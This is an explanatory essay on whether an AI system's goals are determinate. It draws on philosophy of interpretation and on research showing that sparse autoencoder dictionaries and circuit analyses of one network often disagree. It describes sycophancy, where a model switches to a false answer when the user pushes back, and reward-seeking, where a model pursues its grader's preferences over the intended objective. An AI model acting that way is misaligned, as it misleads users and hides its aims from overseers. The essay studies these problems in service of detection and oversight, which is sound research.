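# Is There a Fact of the Matter about an AI System's Goals?

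## What would it mean for there to be no fact about a system's goals?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, arrive at their outputs. Many interpretability researchers hope that developers will one day be able to look inside a network and find out what the system's goals are, instead of guessing from its behavior. This assumes that the system has definite goals to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question that assumption in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They note that several attributions of beliefs and goals may yield identical predictions in the situations people care about, and that there may be no "ground truth" about which of them a system really has.

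Suppose two teams study the same assistant model. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers Canberra, but if the user adds that it is surely Sydney, the model often answers Sydney. One team concludes that the model aims to be accurate and that users' stated opinions lead it into error. The other concludes that the model aims to please, and that it gives most people true answers because most people like them. Each team has competently divided the network's workings into parts and tested the division, and the two teams predict the model's answers about equally well.

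The teams are invented, but the behaviour is well known, and researchers call it sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises. The user's opinion enters early into the running list of numbers that the network keeps for the last piece of the prompt, and then biases which answer the network retrieves. When the researchers switched off the heads involved (components that move information between places in the text), sycophancy fell substantially and factual accuracy stayed largely intact. Bare pushback, such as "Are you sure?", works through different heads, which suppress the correct answer.

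The accuracy team will see an honest process here with two removable faults. But the other team can explain the same result by saying that a network that has lost its information about what this user wants falls back on what users generally want, which is the truth. "Aims to please" also covers several hypotheses. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes between agreeing out of warmth, to gain approval, and to avoid conflict. It also reports a mismatch between a model's internal representations and its observable behaviour, so a team that reads activations and a team that scores answers could reach different conclusions for that reason alone.

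Safety researchers worry much more about another version of this dispute. Developers often train a model by having a grader reward its outputs. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) observes that a model pursuing the grader's judgment and a model pursuing the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In its small programming example, researchers teach a model that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop, and the model starts writing loops that way. The model may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that the user has the same preference. A developer about to release the model would like to know which, because the model would behave differently in the two cases if the grader's preferences differed from the user's.

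### What there is inside a network

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. The input becomes a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. We can write each step as aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), where a₀ is the input and the last list is the output (the notation is close to that of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*). These lists are called activations, and they change with every input. The weights are the numbers inside the functions fₖ. Training sets them, and they don't change afterward in ordinary use.

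Single numbers in these lists seldom mean anything to a human reader, so researchers look for larger parts. A feature, in the most common sense, is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property, such as the text being in French. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers use the word for single neurons, directions, components of circuits, and entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features in a large set. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a confusion that matters more for goals: "feature" sometimes means the part inside the network (which philosophers call the vehicle) and sometimes what that part stands for (the content). Two teams can agree about every vehicle and still disagree about whether a particular one stands for "true"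 or for "what the user wants to hear".

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats a full explanation as a circuit together with a mapping that translates its activations into the variables of a simple algorithm. In the paper's example of a network that recognises rectangles, some components detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last one checks for four right angles. Any such division of a network's activity, whether into features, circuits or the variables of an algorithm, is a decomposition.

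Williams and colleagues see no reason to assume that each network has one true decomposition, though interpretability researchers often write as though it does and good methods will eventually find it. Biologists describe the same animal as a set of organs, as cells and as molecules, and no level is the single correct one. These descriptions don't contradict each other, so several good decompositions of one network need not mean several answers about what its goals are.

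### Goals without minds

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes towards something that can be true or false. A person can believe that it is hot outside or desire that it be hot outside, and these two attitudes towards the same proposition lead to quite different actions. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability therefore has to recover more than concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Recovering the whole proposition would not be enough either, because a system that represents the outbreak of a war may believe that one has started or may have it as a goal.

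To believe something is to take it to be true. A goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about, in the sense that its actions would produce that outcome if its beliefs were true. A value is a standing preference that gives rise to particular goals in many situations. The two teams' dispute is mostly about values. In the simple conversation about Australia, both can grant that the model has the goal of answering "Canberra", but they disagree about what that goal serves.

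None of this requires a mind. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, though nobody need think it has an inner life. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes, partly so that researchers can study them before settling whether machines are conscious. He also distinguishes standing attitudes, which a network would store in its weights, from attitudes active at a given moment, which would appear in its activations. A value could well be a standing attitude, so examining the activations at one moment may miss it.

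Researchers also have to work out a system's goals and beliefs together. Smith and colleagues note that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions usually allows a fair guess at the third. With an animal, researchers can safely assume that hunger and fear shape its desires. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are in doubt, and different combinations of them can explain the same action. For example, a model that aims at accuracy and believes its user is well informed would also switch to Sydney.

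### Four meanings of "no fact of the matter"

A question is underdetermined when the available evidence does not settle it, though it may have a true answer. For example, nobody will ever find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head on the morning he died, but there was a definite number. Sometimes all that is missing is a new kind of test. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which nobody can tell apart by looking, weighing or handling, but which a magnet separates at once. If the dispute about the assistant is like this, one of the teams may be wrong, and a better experiment might show which.

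Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit. The rule F = 1.8C + 32 converts every reading on one scale into a reading on the other, so the two descriptions do not compete, and there is no fact about which is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that some rival interpretations of a speaker's words differ only in this way. This view is hard to apply to the assistant because the conversion has to preserve every consequence, including those for prompts that nobody has tried. For example, "aims to be accurate" and "aims to please" can look equivalent when users want the truth, but they imply different answers to a user who would be pleased by a falsehood.

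Vagueness is a different problem. Counting the hairs of a man with thinning hair will not settle whether he is bald, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary. Chalmers, following Patricia and Paul Churchland, warns that "belief" and "desire" are crude everyday terms with much the same defect, and that AI research may need to build better ones. We can resolve vagueness by deciding how to use the word. Vague words also still have clear cases, such as a man with a full head of hair, who is not bald. A borderline case of having a goal therefore would not show that no system ever has one.

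A question is indeterminate, in the strict sense, when all the physical facts together leave rival answers open. Smith and colleagues give a mild example, in which a man reaches his office and says that he has left his keycard at home. The keycard could be on the bed, in a cupboard, or in his coat pocket. Each of these is a definite proposition, but there may be no further fact about which one he believes, however much anyone learns about him.

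In a famous example, W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, since one is present whenever the other is. Quine held that nothing in the speaker's responses could decide between them. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this was only the ordinary shortage of evidence found in every science. Quine replied that the choice of translation would still be open even if the whole truth about nature were fixed.

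Quine's argument has a weak spot that is directly relevant to neural networks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only physical facts he allowed to bear on translation were facts about the speaker's observable behaviour. Someone who thinks that events inside the head also matter can accept what he says about behaviour and reject his conclusion. Davidson kept much of Quine's picture but did not agree that the remaining choice between interpretations does away with facts about meaning. So people who accept that there are rival interpretations can still disagree over whether the case resembles the two thermometers or something worse. If the assistant's aim were strictly indeterminate, neither team would be mistaken about it, and no experiment could decide between them.

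### Non-identifiability is a result about a method

Much of the technical work on rival explanations uses the statistical term "identifiable". A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. If a payslip shows only a total of 200 euros, the hours worked are not identifiable, because ten hours at 20 euros an hour and twenty hours at 10 both fit. The shares of a rectangle's area that come from its length and from its width are not identifiable either. If the rectangle is four metres by five, any two shares that add up to 20 square metres fit.

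The two cases look alike formally, but the employee worked a definite number of hours, and a timesheet would show how many. With the rectangle, we already have every measurement, and the question still has no answer. A proof that many solutions fit the data and the assumptions cannot show which kind of case we have, because it refers only to the data and the assumptions.

Interpretability researchers are mostly explicit about the limits of their identifiability claims. Méloux and colleagues define the identifiability of an explanation relative to fixed standards of validity, so the verdict may change if the standards do. They also count two explanations as incompatible when both posit the same algorithm but place it in different parts of the network, a disagreement that need not concern the system's goals. Joshi and colleagues write that identifiability is about what structure can be recovered,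 "not about what entities exist". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls identifiability in this field a conceptual analogy for now, because nobody has yet formalised interpretability as an explicit task of statistical inference.

Non-identifiability would show that a system's goals are indeterminate only if three further conditions held. The rival explanations would have to survive every possible test, including tests beyond the method under study. They would have to differ over the goal itself, and nothing in the idea of having a goal could favour one of them. A theorem about circuits or dictionaries does not establish these conditions on its own. Nor would a unique decomposition be enough to show that the system has a determinate goal, because the method's users would still have to say which part, if any, was the goal.

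### Solving for the rest

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) posed the underlying question by imagining a man called Karl and an investigator who starts out knowing every physical fact about him and nothing else. Lewis stated the problem as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest is what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. P covers Karl's movements, the particles that compose him, his history, and the causal dependences among all these, including what would have happened if things had gone differently.

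Lewis imagined an all-knowing investigator to ask how, and how far, the physical facts determine what Karl wants, not to advise real investigators. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs or desires. So if the physical facts, P, leave something open, no further fact settles it: "where determination by P leaves off, there indeterminacy begins." His own proposal for solving the problem is one of several, and requires roughly that Karl be interpreted as a rational agent. He left undecided how many solutions there would be.

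He distinguished two kinds of indeterminacy that are easy to mix up. A compulsive thief may have desires so confused that no description fits everything we expect of desires, and different compromises then give different descriptions. The other kind, in which two conflicting descriptions both fit perfectly, is much harder to believe in. A model that was rewarded in training sometimes for truth and sometimes for approval could plausibly be in the same position as the thief.

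For a neural network, Chalmers replaces P with the computational facts: the system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with the relevant facts about its surroundings. History is included because, on some theories, what an internal state represents depends on what it correlated with during learning. On those theories, two networks with identical weights but different histories might represent different things.

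Lewis said that his problem was not a real-life task, and he was right about people, since nobody has P for a human being. Chalmers thinks it is much closer to a real-life task for AI systems. A researcher with access to a network can record every activation, rerun the same prompt, change a single number and observe the effect. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers already edit prompts, activations, learned features and weights. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a living brain. When two accounts of a person's motives conflict, we can always blame the measurements that nobody could take. A network is an unusually good test case because that explanation is less plausible there.

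Being able to inspect a network's internals does not give us all the evidence about its goals. Nobody can try every prompt, and Chalmers points out that there are facts about what an algorithm will eventually do that no general method can calculate. Reading the network's activations also won't reveal its training history or its users, which are outside it. Even with a complete record of the numbers inside the network, someone has to decide which of them belong together as parts, and analyses of the same network can start to diverge at that step, before anyone mentions a goal.

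## Do feature dictionaries trained on one network agree?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are among the most widely used tools for dividing a network's activity into features. Training an SAE starts from random numbers, so researchers can train a second one on the same activations from a different random start and see whether the same features appear. This tests whether the features belong to the network or only to the training run. Many features reappear and many don't, and the proportion depends heavily on settings that researchers choose before training.

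### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let a be a layer's activation at one token (a word or piece of a word). An SAE computes

z = σ(Ea + c)

â = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E and the list of numbers c turn the activation into one score per feature. The function σ then removes negative scores and, in a well-trained SAE, leaves only a few above zero. The result, z, gives the strength of each feature at this token. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and the columns together are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, then adds the results and a constant b to get â, an approximation of the original activation.

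The main set-up in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses activations of 512 numbers and a dictionary of 8,192 features, at most 64 of which can be active at once. Because there are far more features than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a sum of features. The limit on active features is supposed to narrow them down.

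Training adjusts E, c, D and b to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

L = ‖a − â‖² + αR(z)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. R(z) is a penalty on feature activity, and α sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, and R(z) is the sum of the strengths, called the L1 penalty. The popular TopK design drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest scores. With an L1 penalty, training could lower the loss without making anything sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one, as Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*.

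The loss has no term for what a feature means or how the network later uses it. People or other language models label each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is active.

### Two dictionaries for one circle

Suppose that a layer has only two numbers, and that its activations are spread evenly round a circle of radius one. One dictionary consists of unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another of unit vectors at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point on the circle either lies on one of a dictionary's vectors or falls between two neighbouring ones, and positive amounts of those two rebuild it exactly. For the point at 30 degrees, whose coordinates are (0.866, 0.5), the sums are

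1.155 × (1, 0) + 0.577 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.866, 0.5)

1.155 × (0.5, 0.866) + 0.577 × (0.5, −0.866) = (0.866, 0.5)

The first sum uses the vectors at 0 and 120 degrees, and the second uses those at 60 and 300. The two dictionaries have no direction in common, but the coefficients are the same, so the L1 penalty on this point is 1.732 for both. On other points one dictionary has a lower penalty than the other, but the averages over the whole circle are equal, because the second dictionary is the first rotated by 60 degrees and the data look the same after the rotation. The same is true for any other angle, so infinitely many dictionaries have the same loss, and collecting more data would not favor any one of them.

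A classical theorem gives a condition that rules out part of this problem. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different descriptions that use at most m features each. Otherwise, subtracting one description from the other would give such a sum with at most 2m vectors, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m. In the circle example, m is 2, so the spark would have to be at least 5, but it is only 3 because the three vectors of either dictionary add up to zero.

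The spark condition makes the coefficients unique for a given dictionary. The dictionary itself is unique only if the data also contain the features in enough different combinations. When both conditions hold, dictionaries can differ only in harmless ways, such as the order of their features.

Real activations may not satisfy these conditions, and it is hard to check whether they do. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method is practical for a general dictionary with thousands of features. The theorem also assumes that each activation is exactly a sum of a few features, but real SAEs leave some error, and several dictionaries may fit equally well within that error. Even if there is only one best dictionary, training may not find it, because the loss has many local minima,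 which are solutions that no small adjustment improves.

### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the hope that SAEs would list all of a network's features. Some researchers had wanted to use such a list to check safety properties, for example that a model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random start. Since the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.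 That is loose by everyday standards, but random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. (By this rule the two circle dictionaries share nothing, since their nearest vectors are 60 degrees apart.)

Only about 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The figure was 42% for dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These unmatched features were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in the second run was active on stray characters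 inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that would be informative to a researcher. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

They also found that larger dictionaries agree less. Leask and colleagues (2025) studied size directly by asking whether SAE features are canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes their tests. Leask and colleagues first added to a small dictionary the features of a larger one that resembled nothing in it. The small dictionary's squared error fell by about 10%, so it had been missing information. They then trained another SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a dictionary for GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019). With 2,304 features, about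 four of them active for each direction, this second SAE explained 55% of the variance. Many of the original features could therefore be compounds of simpler ones, although the test did not establish whether the network itself uses the simpler ones.

Features split as dictionaries grow. In Dorrell's example, larger dictionaries replace a feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, with separate features for its digits, its letters and so on. Shi and colleagues describe how dictionaries with too few features merge ones that tend to occur together. An intermediate case is called absorption. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on "short" because a feature for that particular word was active in its place.

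Small dictionaries can agree very well. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 features each from independent starts, and 94% of the features in the first had a match in the second. The 30% for Llama came from a different model, dictionary size and matching rule, so the two results don't conflict, but there is no single figure for how far SAEs agree.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

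Comparing two runs shows how many features recur but gives little information about any one feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They took one run as the anchor and computed a reappearance rate for each of its features, which is the fraction of the other 95 runs containing a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. Two anchor features could match the same feature in another run, but requiring one-to-one matches gave nearly identical results.

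The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs ("stable") and 10% in at most 5% of them ("unstable"). Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

The researchers also compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features, removing four times as many unstable ones because those were active less often. Removing the unstable features barely affected how well the SAE rebuilt the activations, and it had little effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the network. Removing the stable features did much more damage. According to their automatic labels, unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles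 or groups of related meanings. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

Individual unstable features seldom reappeared in other runs, but together they occupied a region of activation space that did, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions along which one run's unstable features varied accounted for another run's unstable features nearly as well as that run's own main directions did. They suggest that each run describes the same region with a different set of axes, as happens on the circle.

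To check that this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. SAEs trained on this data almost always recovered the eighty. Each feature in the plane had a match only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better about where the plane was. The experiment shows that this can happen but, as they acknowledge, not that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way. The region in GPT-2 is also far bigger than a plane. By their measure it takes up around 60% of the available dimensions, so two runs that agree about it agree on much less than two runs that find the same plane.

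The design of the SAE made a large difference:

| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several sparsity levels) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
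| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Dictionaries trained with the L1 design agree almost completely across runs, but they leave the most variance unexplained. Lim and colleagues found that stability depended even more on settings in Pythia-70m. Across three runs at each setting, 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and only 3% when 256 could. At 256, most features had almost stopped responding to anything, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

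In all these comparisons, every run used the same activations in the same order, which probably makes agreement easier. The comparisons therefore measure only the effect of the random start.

### Is the disagreement harmless?

One reply is that SAEs disagree because they describe the same thing in different coordinates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this, finding that language models arrange some concepts along curves and surfaces. The days of the week form a loop in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and ages, temperatures and colours form other smooth shapes. These shapes affect the model's output. Moving an activation gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly.

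A single direction cannot represent a loop. An SAE can cover a loop with a few features that together span the space around it, or with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues find that real SAEs do a messy mixture of both. They expect different runs to give different but equally valid sets of features, because several sets can cover the loop equally well. They recommend searching for groups of features that belong together instead of interpreting features one at a time.

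If this is right, much of the disagreement is like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Anyone with both dictionaries could translate between them, and a question such as whether the text is about a Wednesday would have the same answer in each. But the translation works for the whole group of features, while researchers usually label and edit single features. In the circle example, suppose a researcher switches off the most active feature at the 30-degree point. The first dictionary then leaves a vector of length 0.577 at 120 degrees, and the second, which is an equally good description, leaves one of the same length in the opposite direction, at 300 degrees.

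There is also some evidence that changes of axes do not explain all of the disagreement between dictionaries. Lim and colleagues expected features in crowded parts of a dictionary to be less stable, because there would be more room there to choose different axes, but found that they were more stable. The matches did not seem to be chance effects of crowding, since matched features were active on largely the same tokens (median correlation 0.90). The Supreme Court feature that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two runs could be part of a larger shared structure, but nobody has shown that it is.

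### Can better methods cure it?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a single correct dictionary and that larger SAEs find more of it. Their uniqueness theorem assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K basic features, and that all combinations of K features occur with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits, and any smaller one that fits has to use at least twice as many features on some inputs. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion might be a reason to doubt the assumptions, so they derived predictions from the theory. The main prediction is that an SAE too small to hold every basic feature will still find the most common ones.

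They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. About 70% of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method that does not look for sparse features, never exceeded 15%. Some general features that split as the dictionary grew reappeared at the largest sizes. For words beginning with "a", though, the splitting disappeared once the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features at a time, so it may have come from too strict a limit on that number.

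This is good evidence that SAEs pick up something real and common in the data. It does not show that every feature in a dictionary is like this, since 30% failed the first test and between 41% and 74% failed the second.

Wang and colleagues tried to make SAEs more consistent by training them to put their features in a fixed order of importance. On artificial data, this raised the average similarity between learned and true features from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, the most important features were more consistent than in rival designs, but the dictionary as a whole was less consistent.

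*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well and still activate different features on the same input. It also proves that two runs will nearly agree, in both their dictionaries and their active features, if the reconstruction errors are small, features that occur together are distinct enough, and the data are varied enough. On artificial data, 99.7% of the features that either of two runs activated on an input were active in both under the paper's most elaborate design, compared with 11% for an ordinary TopK SAE. On Pythia 160M, however, the same design did slightly worse than TopK, at 38% against 40%. The best result there was 63%, from the simple change of allowing negative feature strengths. The paper attributes the remaining gap to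 the training process.

Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling features from several SAE runs. They kept the features that reappeared most often and briefly trained the combined dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. Some of its features became less stable during this training, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruct activations.

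The proofs in this field, including those by Peng and colleagues and by Nelson and colleagues, assume that features occur independently enough that no feature accompanies all the others. This assumption may not hold for goals. If the assistant that switches to Sydney represented an aim such as pleasing the user as a feature, that feature might be active on every answer, in which case the theorems would not cover it. If the feature's strength never varied, the SAE might not list it, because the constant b could absorb it.

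### What a recurring feature is evidence of

A feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence about the network. A feature that appears in every run may still not be real, because a method that gave the same dictionary for every network would be stable but uninformative. Shi and colleagues describe a mild version of this problem. One SAE design had a reputation for stability, which Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced to all the runs starting from the same dictionary. The advantage disappeared when the runs had independent starts.

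The loss can also produce agreement by ruling out some arrangements of features. Dorrell proves that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another one is. A network could easily have such a pair, for example one feature for base64 and another for digits in base64. Every well-trained SAE would have to rearrange them, and several runs might well do so in the same way. Their agreement would then reflect what Dorrell calls "the assumptions baked into our tools". In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, the data came from two round clusters, yet a dictionary of 1,000 random features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. A researcher who saw features split in a larger dictionary could easily mistake the split for finer structure in the network.

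Stability is still worth measuring because it can reveal failures that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable features fell sharply, while many of the automatic labels still scored well. This result supports the claim that stable features depend on something the network learned. It does not establish that the network uses those features as separate parts, or that their labels are right.

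None of these studies reports how stable features are when their labels concern a network's own goals or values. The nearest example is a stable GPT-2 feature for "so as to" and similar phrases, which express purposes in the text rather than any purpose of GPT-2. The studies mostly used small text predictors and embedding models, not assistants. Researchers could run the same test on an assistant by training several SAEs and checking whether each contains a feature for what the user wants to hear. Without that test, a developer who trains one SAE and finds no such feature cannot tell whether another run would have produced one.

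## Do circuit analyses of one network agree?

A dictionary of features lists what may be present in a network's activations but doesn't show how the network gets from a prompt to an answer. Circuit analysis tries to show this by finding the circuit behind a behaviour and working out what each part computes. It is more relevant to the two teams' disagreement, since "aims to please" and "aims to be accurate" are partly claims about how the assistant arrives at "Sydney".

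Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways of searching. In "where-then-what", researchers look for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret it. In "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and look for neurons that hold its intermediate results. They test the match with interchange interventions, in which they record some neurons' activations on one input and insert them while the network processes another. They then make the corresponding change in the algorithm and check whether it gives the same output as the network.

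### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits made no mistakes.

They then interpreted the 85 circuits by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. This gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with only two formulas equivalent to XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both formulas fitted the network perfectly under interchange interventions, in 159 placements altogether.

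The paper's appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a similar network, which makes it easier to see how one circuit can have so many. One neuron in this circuit has three levels of activation, and the researcher has to decide which levels count as 0 and which as 1.

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Value with cut-off at 0.777 | Value with cut-off at 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Lowest | 0 | 0 |
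| Both 0 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| One 1, one 0 | Highest | 1 | 1 |

With the higher cut-off, this neuron computes XOR, and the output neuron can pass the result on. With the lower one, this neuron indicates only that the inputs are not both 1, and a neighbouring neuron performs the decisive step. The two accounts differ on where the network computes XOR, but they fit the recorded activations equally well.

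Many of the 24 interpretations differ less than that. They use only six sets of cut-offs, and the four interpretations in each set give every neuron the same value on every input, differing only in the names of the gates. For example, a neuron is an OR gate in one interpretation and copies its first input in another, but these two gates differ only on a combination of inputs that the neuron never receives. The large totals therefore probably overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. The interchange test also ruled out all but four of the 56 formulas for XOR that the researchers tried on this network, although it rules out almost nothing if the mapping between algorithm and network may be arbitrarily complicated.

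Bigger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the number fell only up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that large models, which learn a huge number of tasks, also have fewer. But a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

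### Choosing the smallest circuit

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which simplicity cannot settle the choice. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If we delete either component, the other still gives the right output. The circuit through A and the circuit through B are equally small, and no rule that treats A and B alike can select just one.

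More experiments settle this case. Suppose the input is 0 and a researcher forces B to 1. The full network then outputs 1, but the circuit containing only A still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the results of all such interventions. The question therefore had a true answer, but the original tests could not determine it because they showed only which parts were sufficient. In a large network, it is hard even to establish that a circuit is the smallest, because this requires ruling out every smaller one, as *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out.

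### One model, 7,561 analyses

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers use search procedures that involve many choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that the circuit they find depends on these choices as well as on the model, and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain the result is.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the choices matter. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts, using the same model and software, would write compatible accounts. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary.

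An analyst has to choose a search objective, a replacement for the removed parts, a way of corrupting the prompts, a measure of success, a size threshold, a prompt format and a random sample of prompts. Mahale took every option from published software and registered the plan in advance. One search objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit and 8,279 did not, because no circuit passed the threshold rule. A program with fixed rules then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers it mainly used and how widely it was spread.

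The two analyses in a pair gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that a widely distributed circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers produced it. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges (the connections between components).

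Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is suitable for filing. The evidence passes at tolerance α when π ≥ 1 − α, where π is the share of analyses that give the most common statement. A regulator willing to accept 20% of analyses differing from that statement would need π to be at least 0.8, but here it was 0.411.

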